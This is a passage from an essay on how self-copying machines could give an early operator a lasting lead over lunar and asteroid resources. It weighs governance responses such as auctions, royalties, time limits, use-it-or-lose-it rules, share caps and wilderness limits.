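An operator whose machines could copy themselves would have a cost advantage that grew with every site. The first site would be expensive, but the machines there could build the equipment for the second.

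*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) contains a detailed proposal by a NASA-sponsored group that met in California in the summer of 1980. The group imagined landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. The factory would use only local materials to make more machinery until it could produce complete copies of itself, and people on Earth could reprogram it by remote control.

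The NASA group drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts. Following instructions on a tape, it would pick up parts, check them and join them until it had built a duplicate. It would then copy the tape into the new machine and switch it on. Von Neumann assumed the parts already existed, but a lunar factory would have to make them from soil. The group called this the problem of "closure", meaning whether a factory can provide all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs.

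With full closure, a 100-tonne factory that doubled in size every year would pass 100 million tonnes in 20 years. *Eternity in Six Hours*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, describes machines that take Mercury apart to build solar collectors, which then power more dismantling. They estimate that the planet would be gone in about 31 years. They were studying why humans have seen no sign of aliens, not who would own Mercury, but whoever started the process would end up with a planet's worth of material.

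In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that industrial output could double every few years or even every few months once AI and robots can replace human labour in factories. A country or company that reached space resources first could then turn a temporary lead in technology into a huge material advantage, without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer in absolute terms. They compare this to Russia, which used better military technology to expand its territory about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and still benefits from the land. The comparison is imperfect because Russia conquered inhabited land, but it shows how long the results of an early lead can last.

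The size of the lead depends on how many times the first operator's machines double in number before a rival starts. Suppose two operators have equally good machines that double every year, and one starts a year earlier. The leader always has twice as many machines as the rival, and if both keep digging until nothing is left, it gets about two-thirds of the resource. If the machines double every month, a one-year lead gives the leader 4,096 times as many machines, and the rival gets about 0.024 per cent of the resource. Under a first-come rule, the leader would lawfully own everything it extracted.

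### What could hold a leader back

The mining plans that NASA, Interlune and AstroForge had announced by late 2026 are far more modest, and none involves machines that build copies of themselves.

Self-copying machines would also be short of power. Smelting aluminium on Earth takes roughly 14 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. At that rate, the 20-kilowatt reactor planned for NASA's Moon Base could produce about 12 tonnes a year if it powered nothing else. A factory that doubled every year would also need to double its power supply every year, which means making solar panels or reactors out of lunar soil.

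The need for parts from Earth is probably the most serious obstacle. Suppose the factory can make 99 per cent of its own mass and imports only computer chips and a few other components. In the twentieth year of doubling, it would need about 524,000 tonnes of imports, or more than 5,000 landings with 100 tonnes each. If rockets could deliver only 1,000 tonnes a year, the doubling would end after about ten years. The factory would then grow by a steady 100,000 tonnes a year and reach 1.1 million tonnes in year 20, about a hundredth of what it would reach if it made all its own parts. Whoever controlled the supply of chips could slow it further. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) gives a more hopeful assessment, and places most of the remaining technical work in robotics and 3D printing.

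Demand is uncertain too. The worked example assumes that the site's yield grows by 4 per cent a year. If it never grew, the site would be worth only $2.5 billion, and even the firm with costs of $5 billion would not go. Transport costs also make it harder for anything sold on Earth to compete with what miners produce there. Orbital data centres could become large customers for lunar material, and Google, SpaceX and Blue Origin are interested in them. But Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse consider such data centres unlikely on a meaningful scale before 2030, according to their abstract in *Our research*, a list of papers from Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress.

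Weak demand is a better objection to the idea of a commercial rush than to MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, because a factory that uses its output to build more factories needs no outside customers for a while. Someone would still have to fund years of growth before there was anything to sell, and a government that wanted power more than profit might do so.

Rivals can also respond by copying the technology, refusing to supply parts or threatening the leader on Earth, where its owners live. Jordan Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse consider whether a first mover could lock others out of space, either by taking scarce assets such as the best lunar sites or by using force, such as shooting down rockets at launch. They estimate about an 85 per cent chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5 per cent chance that it leads to a decisive advantage. These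 estimates are judgements, but they come from people who take fast growth seriously, so they count against treating permanent domination as the likely result.

One reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied by asking whether space adds anything to a leader's advantage, since very fast growth on Earth could already let an actor with more than half of the world's resources pull further ahead. The best answer is that good sites in space are scarce and unowned, so a leader could take them without buying or conquering anything. This applies to polar ridges but hardly to asteroid iron, which is too plentiful for anyone to monopolize soon.

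### Auctions, royalties and time limits

Haddock prefers an auction in which a government claims the resource, waits until it is worth using and sells it to the highest bidder, so nobody gains by arriving early. In the worked example, equal rivals would bid up to $0.625 billion today for the right to the site, and the winner would wait until year 35 to use it. If one firm had costs of $5 billion, it would win once the bidding passed $0.625 billion and keep the other half of its $1.25 billion gain. The public would receive the winning bid, but the site would go to the same firm as under a first-come rule.

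An auction is difficult because nobody owns the Moon, so nobody can sell it. Haddock notes that when a resource has no national owner, the race shifts to governments, which compete to become the seller. States would have to create an auctioneer together, and it could sell temporary priority rights, like those in the Hague proposals, without selling the ground.

A royalty can also slow the race, because it makes the prize smaller. In Lueck's model, the right royalty is g divided by r, which is 50 per cent in the example. Equal rivals would then have no reason to claim the site before year 35, and the royalties would be worth $0.625 billion today, all the value the race would have destroyed. But the same royalty would hold back a firm with costs of $5 billion until year 35, though its best date is year 17. The total gain would fall from $1.25 billion to about $0.94 billion. Nobody knows the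 true growth rate, and Haddock warns that such taxes need a great deal of information and give officials room for abuse.

A time limit works in a similar way. If the winner could keep the site for only about 17 years, equal rivals would again wait until year 35. This could suit a sunlit ridge, which is as good at the end of the term as at the start. An ice deposit would also need a limit on tonnes, because the operator would otherwise try to dig up everything before the term ran out, and AI-run machines working day and night could probably do it.

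Use-it-or-lose-it rules prevent hoarding, but they can also lead companies to build earlier than they should. A company that could hold the example site for free would sensibly wait until year 35 to build, but it would build sooner if it could lose the site by leaving it idle. The rule is still worth having where others want to use the site now, but it is less useful for deposits that nobody needs for decades.

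### Limits on share and pace

None of these measures stops one operator from taking most of the resources if its costs are lowest. A cap would prevent this directly, for instance by allowing no operator more than a fifth of the lit ridges near the lunar south pole. The cap would have to count companies under common control as one operator, because otherwise a leader could register a new company for each ridge and have AI agents run them all. It should probably also apply to countries, because a government could license five friendly companies.

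In the example, a cap wastes money by giving the site to a firm with costs of $10 billion instead of to the cheaper firm. That waste seems acceptable for a handful of scarce sites, because the cap keeps others from being shut out. For ordinary soil or asteroid iron, a cap on shares would do little good until someone had taken an appreciable fraction.

The pace of growth may be easier to control than shares, because inspectors could count factories more easily than they could measure ore. A licence could forbid machines from copying themselves without approval, or allow a fixed number of copies and require a report before the next batch. Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor go much further in Forethought's *a nightwatchman on every probe*, proposing that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a short list of rules, including rules against wasteful racing for resources.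 They admit that this could lock in bad rules, and that a bug shared by all the enforcers would be disastrous. Such a drastic measure seems unnecessary within the solar system, where governments can still reach the operators on Earth.

Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose that humanity as a whole use no more than an eighth of the solar system. That would still allow a great deal of extraction, because an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times the Earth's estimated reserves of iron ore. They chose an eighth because it is three doublings away from exhaustion. If use grew at 3.5 per cent a year, people would reach the limit in about 400 years and exhaust everything some 60 years later.

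Self-copying machines would greatly shorten that schedule. If use doubled every year, the 400 years would become about 20, and the last three doublings would take three years. The UN working group on space resources has needed five years just to draft non-binding principles. To keep use below one-eighth, states would therefore have to agree on that limit and how to enforce it well before anyone approached it.

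The limit's effect also depends on what people measure. An eighth of the Moon's surface is nearly 5 million square kilometres, while the best-lit ridges cover about one square kilometre, so miners could take every ridge and stay far below the limit. To protect the ridges, states would have to apply the limit to each scarce resource separately. Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?* reports that Elvis and Milligan are open to trade-offs, such as letting settlers use more of Mars in return for protecting more of the asteroid belt. Some people would reject the conservationist premise altogether. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (Likavčan, 2025) contrasts the conservationist outlook with a constructivist one.

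Even a well-measured wilderness rule would not spread resources more evenly, since one operator could take the whole eighth left open to extraction. A smaller pool might even intensify the race to extract. To leave resources for latecomers, the proposal would also need to cap each operator's share.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a good reason for settling such caps early. While nobody knows who will lead, a guaranteed 20 per cent share is worth more to most countries than a 20 per cent chance of everything, so even likely leaders have a reason to agree. Once one country is clearly ahead, it no longer has that reason. They also argue that if a seizure of resources clearly broke international law, other governments would be more likely to step in while they still could. A first-come rule without a cap makes intervention less likely, because each load the leader extracted would look lawful and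 none would be large enough on its own to justify a response.
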